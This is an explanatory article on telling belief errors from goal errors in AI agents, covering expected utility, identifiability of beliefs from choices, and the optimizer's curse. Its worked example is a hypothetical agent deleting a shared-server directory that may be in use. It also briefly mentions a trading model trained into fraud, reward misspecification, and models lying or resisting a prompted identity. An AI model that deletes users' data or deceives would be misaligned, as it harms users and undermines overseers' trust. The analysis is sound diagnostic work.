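# How Errors in an AI's World Model Become Value Failures Under Optimization

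## Beliefs, goals and decisions in an AI system

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings, picks an action and observes what follows. To pick well, it needs predictions about what each action will cause and a ranking of the possible results from best to worst. Either can be wrong. An agent may destroy something its owners care about because its ranking gives the loss too little weight, or because it predicted that no loss would occur. The two failures can look the same from outside, but they need different fixes, because better information can correct a false prediction but not a bad ranking.

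Search makes an agent's factual errors more harmful. An agent that compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted score tends to pick a plan whose score is too high by mistake, so a factual error that would be harmless in most choices can determine what the agent does. Decision theory explains how predictions and rankings combine into a choice. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards.

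### From prediction to choice

At each moment the environment is in some *state*, and the agent's action moves it to another, possibly with an element of chance. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a *world model* as an approximation of that function with bounded error. A slightly wider definition is more useful for diagnosis, in which a world model is whatever a system uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. This includes an estimate of the present state, since an action's effect depends on the state in which the agent takes it.

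A *reward function* scores states or actions. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. The *return* is the sum of the rewards the agent receives while following a policy, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. A policy's *expected return* is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probability. It therefore depends on the world model and the reward function, and an error in either can inflate it.

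Maximizing expected return is a special case of an older rule from decision theory. For each action $a$, multiply the probability of each outcome $o$ by its utility (its numerical worth), add up the products, and choose the action with the largest total:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The beliefs are in $P$ and the goals are in $U$. A *belief error* is a false or badly calibrated prediction or assumption that affects a choice. A *goal error* is a ranking of outcomes that differs from the one the designers intended.

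Suppose an agent clearing space on a shared server finds a directory. Deleting it has a utility of +10 if nobody uses it and −100 if somebody does, and leaving it alone has a utility of 0. The true chance that somebody uses it is 0.3. The expected utility of deleting it is then 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so a well-informed agent with the intended utilities leaves the directory alone.

Agent A has the right utilities but believes the chance that the directory is in use is only 0.05. It computes an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5 and deletes the directory. Agent B has the right belief, 0.3, but scores the loss of a directory in use at −10 instead of −100. It computes 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 and also deletes the directory, so the server log records the same command in both cases.

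Agent A's mistake is harmful because it puts the believed chance of use on the wrong side of the threshold for deleting. With the intended utilities, deleting breaks even when that chance is 1/11, or about 0.09. Had A believed 0.15, it would still have been wrong by half, but it would have left the directory alone. A belief of 0.08 when the truth was 0.10 would have been nearly right, but A would have deleted the directory. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) uses a two-action task to prove that, however small the permitted error in the predicted transitions, there is a case in which it reverses the order of the two actions. A world model can also be completely wrong about some feature of the next state and still give every policy its correct value, if no reward depends on that feature. Average prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a belief error caused a given action. That depends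 on whether the error changed how the action compared with its alternatives.

The damage an error does also depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how many options a search or training process compares and how strongly it favours the top-scoring ones. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, vary the strength of this preference with a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $Q$ is the action's estimated value. A large $\alpha$ makes the choice nearly random. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the policy becomes certain to pick the action with the highest estimate. Agent A estimates +4.5 for deleting and 0 for leaving. Under this policy, at $\alpha = 10$ it deletes 61% of the time, for a true expected value of about −14. At $\alpha = 1$ it deletes 99% of the time, for about −22.7. A coin flip would give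 −11.5. The agent's belief and utilities are the same in every case, so all the extra damage comes from following the estimate more closely.

Karwowski and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment for goal errors in small simulated worlds where the planner knew the transitions exactly and only the reward was wrong. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true return first rose with optimization pressure and then fell. This figure depends on how they sampled worlds and rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems fail, but it shows that a perfect world model does not protect against a wrong reward.

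### Where beliefs and goals sit

Agents A and B were easy to tell apart because their beliefs and utilities were written out. Real systems differ in how much of this information an engineer can read.

A *model-based* agent comes closest to the textbook picture. It learns a transition model and a reward function, then, as Murphy describes, works out a policy by looking ahead or by dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) represents the learned model as a pair, with one part for transitions and one for rewards. An engineer can find the 0.05 in Agent A's transition part or the −10 in Agent B's reward part, and can change either part without changing the other. The two may not be fully separate, though, since a learned reward function can have factual assumptions of its own built in.

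A *model-free* agent learns which actions are best directly from interaction. In Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, it stores one number for each state and action, and in the ideal case the numbers satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

The first term is reward. The second is an average over the next states $s'$, so it depends on how the world behaves as well as on later rewards. Training combines both terms into a single number. Suppose such an agent stores 4.5 for deleting the directory. A 0.05 chance of use and a loss of 100 would produce that number, but so would a 0.3 chance and a loss of about 8.3. If the chance of use is not among the agent's inputs, an engineer has no obvious place to enter a corrected probability and can only retrain the number. Some policy-based methods store no values at all, only the probability of each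 action.

"Model-free" describes the training method, however, and does not settle what the trained agent contains. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have a world model encoded in its policy. Their procedure offers the agent a series of either-or goals and notes which branch it pursues. Because a competent agent goes for the branch it is more likely to complete, each choice carries information about the underlying probabilities. If the agent handles goals of up to $n$ sub-goals, and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in a recovered probability $P$ is at most

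$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.3, goals 50 steps deep and $\delta = 0.1$, that comes to about 0.10. However, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not encode any transition probabilities, even if it is optimal.

The theorem recovers the *true* dynamics because it assumes that the agent succeeds, so it does not cover Agent A, whose model differs from the truth. Richens and colleagues handle this case by assuming instead that the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, and the same procedure then returns that model. But someone using the procedure to investigate a mistake must already know which goal the agent is pursuing. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal; inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a policy and a world model; this procedure infers a world model from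 a policy and a goal. Each needs two of the three as input, and behaviour alone supplies only the policy. The proof also assumes that the agent observes its environment in full, and it shows that the policy contains the information in the model, not that the agent uses that information to plan.

Inferring an AI system's goal from its training setup is no safer. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) criticize the common assumption that training produces a model that satisfies its stated objective. Networks have limited capacity, training data are finite, and optimizers stop before reaching the best solution, so the trained model will almost certainly depart from the objective to some degree. This does not show that the network has acquired a different goal, since an image classifier that mislabels a few photographs has not. But it does mean that a correct reward function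 cannot rule out a goal error in the trained agent.

A language model is a network trained to predict text and then trained further to act as an assistant or agent. It is the hardest of the three to interpret because the same weights produce the remark that a directory looks unused and the command that deletes it, and no component is labeled "belief" or "goal". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) matches an AI system's models of the world to beliefs, its goals to desires, and its probabilities to credences, or degrees of belief. It remains open whether this match is more than an analogy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that philosophers have no universally accepted theory of belief and that ascribing beliefs to machines is controversial.

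For diagnosis, it is enough to say that an agent "believes 0.05" if putting that number into the expected-utility rule helps predict what the agent does across many situations. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, apply a standard of this kind and find that the most capable models meet it well and weaker ones much less so. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, add a possible source of error besides wrong beliefs and wrong preferences, one that the expected-utility rule leaves out. The step that turns beliefs and preferences into an action can fail, so that the agent has the relevant information but acts as if it did not.

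### Two uses of "misaligned"

People often call an agent that deletes the wrong directory misaligned, but the word can describe either an agent's behaviour or its goals. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what its developers or users intended. Its mildest example is a chatbot that misunderstands the context and advises walking to a car wash. By that definition Agents A and B are both misaligned, so the term does not distinguish between them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a *goal* misaligned to the extent that it conflicts with aligned goals, and only Agent B has such a goal.

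Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from mistakes in a third way in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a safety plan from Google DeepMind. They call it misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and a mistake when the system did not know. Their example of a mistake is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. But they use "knowing" very broadly, to cover any cause of the harm that is present in the system or its training, including false beliefs. They therefore class as misalignment a scenario in which training rewards a stock-trading system for undetected fraud until it "honestly" believes that its trades were legitimate.

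Agent A's error could therefore be either a mistake or misalignment. It is a mistake if the agent believed 0.05 because nobody gave it the access logs, and misalignment if training had rewarded it for optimistic guesses about unused files. Shah and colleagues concede that flawed training inputs and flawed cognition may not separate cleanly. Their distinction is useful for deciding who should have prevented the harm, but it is too coarse for choosing a repair because it puts a trained-in false belief and a wrong goal in the same category.

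The terms "belief error" and "goal error" avoid the ambiguity only if the designers' intention is fixed in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that otherwise almost any bad outcome can later pass for unintended. Agent B has a goal error only because the designers set their figure of −100 before the deletion. A bad result alone doesn't establish either kind of error. A directory with a 0.05 chance of being in use will sometimes be in use, and an agent with accurate beliefs and the right utilities would still have deleted it.

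### Correcting the belief

A *belief-correction test* distinguishes the two agents. It changes what a system believes, holds everything else fixed, and checks whether the bad behaviour stops. If both agents are told that the chance of use is 0.3, Agent A recomputes, gets −23 and stops. Agent B already believed this, so it still gets +4 and deletes.

The result depends on the probability given to the agents. If both are told that the directory is certainly in use, Agent A computes −100 and Agent B computes −10, so both stop. Someone who saw only this result might conclude that B had been misinformed and give it better usage data, but B would still delete directories with a 30% chance of being in use. The table adds Agent C, which has both faults.

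| Agent | Initial belief | Score for deleting a directory in use | Initial result | Told 0.3 | Told "certainly in use" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | −100 | +4.5, deletes | −23, stops | −100, stops |
| B | 0.3 | −10 | +4, deletes | +4, deletes | −10, stops |
| C | 0.05 | −10 | +9, deletes | +4, deletes | −10, stops |

A test can separate the explanations only at a belief where they predict different actions. Deleting stops being worthwhile above a probability of 1/11 with the intended utilities and above 1/2 with Agent B's, so the test must use a probability between those two figures. To find this range, an investigator must specify the suspected wrong utilities beforehand, at least roughly. A less severe goal error narrows the range. If B had scored the loss at −80, the upper end would be 1/9, and the test would have to use a probability between about 0.09 and 0.11.

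A negative result does not rule out a false belief. Agent C keeps deleting after its belief is corrected, which reveals its goal error but leaves the false belief unnoticed. Correcting only the utilities stops Agent B but not Agent C, which then computes the same +4.5 as Agent A. Agent C stops only when both are corrected. The extreme test is also useful, because an agent that deletes a directory it is certain is in use either sees no harm in the loss or does not act on its belief, as in the failure that Okcu and colleagues describe.

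In practice, it is hard to change one belief in a language model and hold everything else fixed. The sentence "this directory is in use" can also hint that the user would object to deletion, which gives the model information about goals as well as the fact. The new belief may also differ from the old one in ways that a single answer does not reveal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports that a model can make the same prediction from a stated rate as from a record of observations, yet respond differently to new evidence.

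To diagnose a failure, the investigator first writes down the intended ranking of outcomes and works out which combinations of belief and goal fit the observed behaviour. The investigator then considers how a false belief could have raised the bad action's score, whether through selection among noisy estimates, errors in a learned model, misleading correlations in the training data, or factual mistakes in the reward. Next, the investigator corrects the suspected belief, using a value for which the remaining explanations predict different behaviour, and checks whether ordinary experience would have corrected it before choosing a repair.

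## What behaviour alone can and cannot show

A single deletion fits Agents A, B and C equally well. Observing more of the agent's choices helps up to a point, and adding one option is enough to distinguish A from B. Suppose the agent can also archive the directory on slower storage, which the designers value at +6 if nobody uses the directory and −20 if somebody does. Agent A has the intended utilities and puts the probability that somebody uses the directory at 0.05. It computes +4.7 for archiving and +4.5 for deleting, so it archives. Agent B puts the probability at 0.3 and gives harm to users a tenth of the intended weight. It computes +3.6 for archiving and +4 for deleting, so it deletes.

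For any agent that maximizes expected utility, there are others with different beliefs and utilities that make all the same choices. We cannot tell these agents apart from their choices alone, however many we observe.

### Different beliefs, same choices

Expected utility depends on beliefs and utilities only through their products. If an agent's belief in each state $s$ changes from $p(s)$ to $q(s)$, multiplying every utility in that state by $p(s)/q(s)$ cancels the change:

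$$\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,U(a,s)\right] = \sum_s p(s)\,U(a,s)$$

The equation holds for every action $a$, as long as neither belief gives any state a probability of zero. If we change Agent A's believed chance of use from 0.05 to the true figure, 0.3, we must multiply its utilities in the "unused" state by 0.95/0.7, about 1.36, and those in the "in use" state by 0.05/0.3, or one sixth. This gives a new agent, D.

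| Agent | State of the directory | Belief | Utility of deleting | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | unused | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 |
| A | in use | 0.05 | −100 | −5 |
| D | unused | 0.7 | 13.57 | 9.5 |
| D | in use | 0.3 | −16.67 | −5 |

Agents A and D leave identical server logs. Both compute an expected utility of +4.5 for deleting and +4.7 for archiving, which D values at 8.14 in one state and −3.33 in the other. Agent A has the intended utilities but a false belief, so it needs better usage data. Agent D's belief is true, but it needs different utilities because it has far too little concern for directories in use.

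New evidence does not distinguish the two agents if both interpret it in the same way. Suppose a recent log-in appears, and both consider it four times as likely if somebody uses the directory. Agent A's belief that the directory is in use rises from 0.05 to 0.17, and Agent D's rises from 0.3 to 0.63. Their scores for deleting fall to −9.1 and −5.5, so neither deletes the directory. The evidence multiplies $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between the agents' products unchanged across states. Both agents therefore stop deleting at the same threshold, when the evidence is more than 1.9 times as likely for a directory in use as for one that is not.

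### The worth of a bet

Bets are the traditional way to measure belief. An investigator could offer each agent a token that pays out only if the directory is in use, and see how much of a guaranteed token it would give up in exchange. Agent A would give up 0.05. Agent D assigns a probability of 0.3 to the directory being in use, but everything it receives in that state, including tokens, has only a sixth of its usual utility, so it values the bet at 0.3 × 1/6, which is also 0.05. An investigator who assumes that a token is worth the same in both states would wrongly conclude that D assigns the same probability as A.

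The assumption that an outcome's worth does not vary with the state in which it occurs is called *state-independence*. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, the best-known foundation for expected utility with subjective probabilities, do not show that a person's choices reveal a unique set of beliefs, though they seemed to. Baccelli (2019) explains why in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. The axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence but permit the rescaling that produces Agent D. Choices reveal unique beliefs only if the theorist also assumes state-independence, and no choice can confirm that assumption, because the rescaled agent would have chosen the same way.

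Baccelli illustrates the problem with two currencies. Suppose they trade one for one if it rains, but one unit of the second buys two of the first if it stays dry. Someone who bets in the first currency as if the chance of rain were 1/2 will bet in the second as if it were 1/3. There is no more reason to treat one currency as constant in value than the other, so the bets alone cannot show which figure is the person's belief. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work within Savage's framework but let utility depend on events. The resulting probabilities are not unique, and Karni and Schmeidler turn to economic theory for a reason to select one set.

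State-independence is often a reasonable assumption for a token unconnected to the directory. It is less reasonable for disk space, which may be worth more when people are busy on the server. The assumption also has no effect unless some outcome can occur in both states. "Deleted while unused" and "deleted while in use" are different outcomes, so the assumption doesn't constrain the original choice between deleting the directory and leaving it.

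Whether A and D are different agents or two descriptions of the same agent matters only if some further test or repair would affect them differently. Better usage data would, because it would raise A's belief to 0.3 and stop its deletions but leave D as it was. Elliott's draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more cautious. They treat a belief as whatever helps to predict behaviour, and accept that there may be no fact about which of several equally predictive beliefs a system has.

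### When actions carry their own probabilities

Savage's theory requires an agent to have preferences between gambles that may be impossible, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker developed an alternative that drops these gambles. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains that the agent instead ranks propositions, such as "I go for a swim", and values each at the utility it expects if the proposition is true. Every proposition keeps the probability the agent gives it. The agent's preferences are therefore about the world as it believes it to be, but they contain less information than in Savage's theory, and its beliefs are harder to infer from them.

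If the utility scale is set so that a proposition certain to be true scores zero, the following changes preserve every preference:

$$P' = P\,(1 + cU), \qquad U' = \frac{aU}{1 + cU}$$

Here $a$ is positive and $c$ is any number that keeps $1 + cU$ above zero. A positive $c$ produces an agent that considers good outcomes more likely but gains less from the best of them. Beliefs are unique only if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, in which case $c$ must be zero.

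In *Probability Is Real and Value Is Complex*, Abram Demski gives a geometric version, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant and an earlier observation by Vladimir Nesov. He draws each event as an arrow whose horizontal length is its probability and whose vertical length is its probability times its utility, so the arrow's slope is the event's utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle changes the probabilities and utilities but keeps the order of the slopes, provided no probability becomes negative.

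In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth +1 and the right −1. In Right World, the right path is worth +0.5 and the left −0.5. At first, the choice of path is independent of which world the traveller is in. After the traveller's probabilities and values are rotated together by 30 degrees, the chance of being in Left World is about 25% given a left turn and 69% given a right turn. Going left still has the higher score.

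The rotated traveller seems to believe that choosing a path is evidence about which world this is. Demski accepts this as a counterintuitive fact. Axioms such as Savage's rule the rotation out, but he considers that cheating. One reader of the post objected that anyone who thinks the two worlds are equally likely whichever path they take can reject the rotated probabilities. For diagnosis, this objection is a good reason to prefer the original probabilities, but it relies on an assumption about the agent's beliefs.

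### When the agent may not be rational

All the rival explanations so far assume an agent that maximizes expected utility. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer about an agent's preferences without knowing how rational the agent is. They write about AI systems that try to learn what humans want, but their main argument applies to any policy.

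"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) divides an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's competence and biases, so a false belief belongs there too. A pair $(p, R)$ explains a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that connects them. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$, which proves the theorem. An agent that deletes a directory might therefore want it gone, want it kept or want nothing at all.

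Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also faces ambiguity, but an observer can reduce it by watching an optimal agent in many environments. More observation doesn't help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and reward function, and they construct three explanations that are about as short as any can be:

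- The planner always outputs $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate $\pi$, and these explanations contain little more. Another rival explanation reverses the sign of the true reward and has the planner reverse it back before planning. The policy is the same and the program is barely longer than the correct explanation's, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent's reward function from its negative.

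The paper describes limits to its argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character "0". The results therefore apply only to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. The claim that the correct explanation is more complex than the trivial ones is a conjecture based on how intricate human biases are. It may be false for an artificial agent with a short, hand-written reward function and a standard planning algorithm. Even then, the explanation with the reversed reward would be about as simple as the correct one.

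People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, their term for prior views about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### What can break the tie

The simplest normative assumption is that the agent roughly maximizes expected utility. This rules out the perverse planners but not Agents A and D. An investigator who also knows the agent's goal can use the procedure of Richens and colleagues to recover the agent's world model, provided the agent really adopts the goals it is given.

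Another option is to change the environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility according to their own causal model. They assume this model is *grounded*, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where observers watched the agent. In their example, a medical system has learned the exact effects of two treatments, and doctors want to use it on patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by another drug. Two causal models can agree on everything the doctors have observed and still favour opposite treatments for these patients. On a scale where the largest possible difference is 1, the system might consider the first treatment better by up to 0.4 or the second better by up to 0.8.

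Watching the system in several environments, with different variables held fixed by experiment, narrows these ranges. But grounding assumes that the system makes no errors like Agent A's in the environments already observed. When Bellot and colleagues allow the system's probabilities to be slightly wrong, the limits widen to 0.55 and 0.88. If the system's real utility may be unrelated to the one the doctors measure, both limits become 1 and its behaviour rules nothing out. So interventions can narrow down an agent's beliefs only if something else constrains its goal.

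Beliefs are also easier to identify from behaviour if the agent can influence the state. Suppose it can ask users to move their files first, and Agent A believes that this would cut the chance of use from 0.05 to 0.02. To keep matching A's scores with its own utilities, D would need probabilities of 0.12 for "in use" and 0.72 for "unused", which add up to only 0.84. The match fails because the agent now compares options that carry different probabilities, whereas a log-in changes the probabilities for every option at once. Baccelli proves that with enough variety in how options affect the probabilities, only one set of beliefs fits the behaviour. Baccelli calls this a partial solution because the proof assumes that influencing the state does not itself lower the agent's utility and that the value of an outcome does not depend on the action that produced it.

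An investigator can also ask the agent about imagined choices. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), which generalizes a result by Karni and Schmeidler, combines real choices with preferences over imagined lotteries. Each lottery assigns stated probabilities to combinations of a state and a prize. When offered a 0.9 chance of clearing an unused directory and a 0.1 chance of destroying one in use, Agent A computes an expected utility of −1 and declines, while Agent D computes about +10.5 and accepts. Such answers reveal the agent's utilities, and its real choices then reveal its beliefs. This works only if the agent accepts the stated odds and ranks imagined outcomes the same way it ranks real ones.

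Language models often violate that condition. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon the claim. When they had it play characters from MASK, a test of honesty, it almost always returned to its own identity when asked to stop roleplaying. A premise in a prompt may therefore change what a model believes or only lead it to play a role. Questioning is also least reliable when a model has a reason to lie.

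Looking inside the agent can separate explanations that fit all of its observed choices. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls against Bob, who is betting confidently. She may want to win and think the cards make that likely, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think his confidence makes a win unlikely. Written out as programs, these explanations are easy to tell apart, because one calls when her estimated chance of winning is high and the other calls when it is low. But this only helps if the variable labeled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Measurements inside a language model face the same difficulty, and the model's internal variables are not labeled.

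Training history is evidence about which explanation was likely before the behaviour was observed. If the training reward deducted 100 for each lost directory that was in use, and the agent rarely encountered directories in use, Agent A is a better guess than Agent D. Smith and colleagues point out that biologists can rely on animals' basic drives, such as feeding and fleeing, when they infer what an animal believes, whereas nobody knows which drives to attribute to a language model. Training records are not conclusive, because a system may not acquire what its training rewarded. Smith and colleagues add that even when engineers deliberately train a model on documents that assert a false claim, the model sometimes fails to adopt it, especially if the claim is implausible.

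### What a belief correction assumes

The belief-correction test does separate A from D. Agent A stops when told that the chance of use is 0.3, but Agent D already believed this, so it still computes +4.5 and deletes. The test succeeds where shared evidence failed because it sets both agents' beliefs to the same number instead of shifting each by the same factor.

However, an investigator sees only the message and the response. Suppose Agent D treats the message as new evidence, just strong enough to move Agent A's belief from 0.05 to 0.3. Agent D's belief then rises from 0.3 to 0.78, its score for deleting falls to −9.9, and it stops too. The investigator would wrongly conclude that Agent D had been misinformed.

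State-independence is what an investigator needs to read beliefs from bets. A correction replaces it with other assumptions, each of which needs support from something besides the choice under investigation:

- The agent chooses roughly by expected utility, so that a change in belief affects its choice in a predictable way.
- The agent adopts the stated probability as its belief, instead of adding the message to what it already believed.
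- The message leaves the agent's utilities alone.
- The agent treats the situation as real, and would act the same way on a live server.

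## Checking for the optimizer's curse

A belief-correction test requires choosing a belief that may be wrong. When an agent has compared many options, its score for the winning option is a good candidate, because chance alone can make that score too high. Suppose the agent clearing the server considers 100 directories, each with a true 0.3 chance of being in use, so that deleting any one is worth −23. The agent has the intended utilities, but its estimated score for each directory is −23 plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. It deletes the directory with the highest score if that score is above zero, and otherwise deletes nothing.

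An agent that looked at only one directory would delete it about 1% of the time. With ten directories, the chance that it deletes one rises to about 10%, and with a hundred, to about 66%. A longer search gives the agent more chances to find a directory whose score is wrong enough to make deletion look justified, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

The option with the highest estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in their 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*.

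### Why the winner disappoints

Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Suppose option $k$ has the highest estimate and option $j$ is truly the best. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof in one line:

$$V_k - \mu_k \;\ge\; V_k - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because $j$ is at least as good as $k$, and the second because $k$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, since $V_j$ is unbiased and the noise doesn't affect which option is truly best. The left-hand side is the winner's overestimate, so it must average zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on the same result, adds that it averages exactly zero only if the agent is certain to pick the best option.

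In Smith and Winkler's main example, every option is worth exactly 0 and the estimates have independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one estimate falls below $v$, then $F(v)^n$ is the probability that all $n$ do, so the highest estimate tends to rise with $n$. It averages 0.85 for 3 options, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. In the server example the noise is ten times larger, so the highest score among 100 directories averages −23 + 25.1, or about +2.1.

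Options of equal value are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, but an error in their simulation made the published figures too low. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

| Gap Δ, in standard deviations of the noise | Expected overestimate, as published in 2006 | Corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the best option |
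|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

With a gap of 1, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by about half a standard deviation. A disappointing result is therefore weak evidence that the agent should have chosen something else. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly argues in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast and the decision may be fine.

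The optimizer's curse is weaker when estimates share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and picking the option with the higher estimate overstates its value by half a unit on average. If both errors come from the same mistaken figure, the estimates are too high or too low together, and choosing between them adds no bias. An agent that applied one wrong usage rate to every directory could misjudge all of them, but not because of the optimizer's curse.

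### When the correction changes the choice

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to trust each estimate only as far as its noise allows. The agent needs a *prior*, which is what it expects of the options before it sees any estimates. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise in estimate $i$ is normal with variance $s_i^2$, Bayes' rule gives a corrected estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_i \mid V_i] = m + b_i\,(V_i - m), \qquad b_i = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s_i^2}$$

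The fraction $b_i$ is the reliability of the estimate. A precise estimate barely shrinks toward the prior mean, while a very noisy one shrinks almost all the way to it.

If every option has the same prior and the same amount of noise, $b_i$ is the same for all of them and the correction does not change the ranking. The agent would have picked the same option, and only its forecast was wrong.

When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting them can change which option ranks highest. Suppose the prior mean is 5 and the prior variance is 4. One option has an estimate of 10 with a noise variance of 1, so its reliability is 0.8 and its corrected estimate is 9.0. Another has a higher estimate of 12 but a noise variance of 16, so its reliability is 0.2 and its corrected estimate is 6.4, which is lower than the first option's.

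An option of known value can produce the same reversal, and many agents have one because they can usually do nothing. The 100 directories have equally noisy scores, so the correction does not change their order. But leaving them all alone is worth exactly 0. If the agent's prior for the value of deleting a directory has a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has the same standard deviation, the correction lowers a top score of +2.1 to about −10.5. That is below 0, so the agent deletes nothing.

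*SAGE* (2026) applies the formula to a system in which an AI agent rewrites prompts and keeps the versions that score best. The recorded gains over successive rounds add up to 29.4%. *SAGE* treats this total as inflated and reduces it substantially, because the noise in each measurement was larger than the typical difference between prompts.

If the prior is right, choosing the highest of the corrected estimates does not bring the curse back. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post by Luke Muehlhauser, objected that it should, since corrected estimates are still estimates. But while the raw estimates are right on average for a given true value, which the agent doesn't know, the corrected ones are right on average for a given set of raw estimates, which the agent has when it chooses. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the correction also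 leads to choices that are, on average, at least as good as those based on the raw estimates.

Both guarantees depend on the prior. In the two-option example, raising the prior variance from 4 to above 36.5 makes the noisy option win again. As the prior becomes completely flat, $b_i$ approaches 1 for every option and the correction disappears. People who are unsure what to expect tend to choose wide priors, so some of the bias usually remains.

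One response is to estimate the prior from the results of many past decisions. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian methods may be especially sensitive to the prior when the results were selected for being high. Their method adjusts shrinkage separately for each experiment. In a 2026 version of the paper, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues report that it reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in experiments at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

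### The maximum inside Q-learning

Q-learning selects among noisy estimates during training as well as when it acts, because each update uses the highest stored value among the next actions, discounted by $\gamma$. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that this maximum is too high on average whenever the stored values contain errors. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors are independent and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, the expected overestimate is

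$$\gamma\,\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

With four actions, errors of up to 10 in either direction and $\gamma = 0.99$, the overestimate is about 5.9. The agent then stores the inflated figure and uses it to update the values of earlier actions, so the error can spread.

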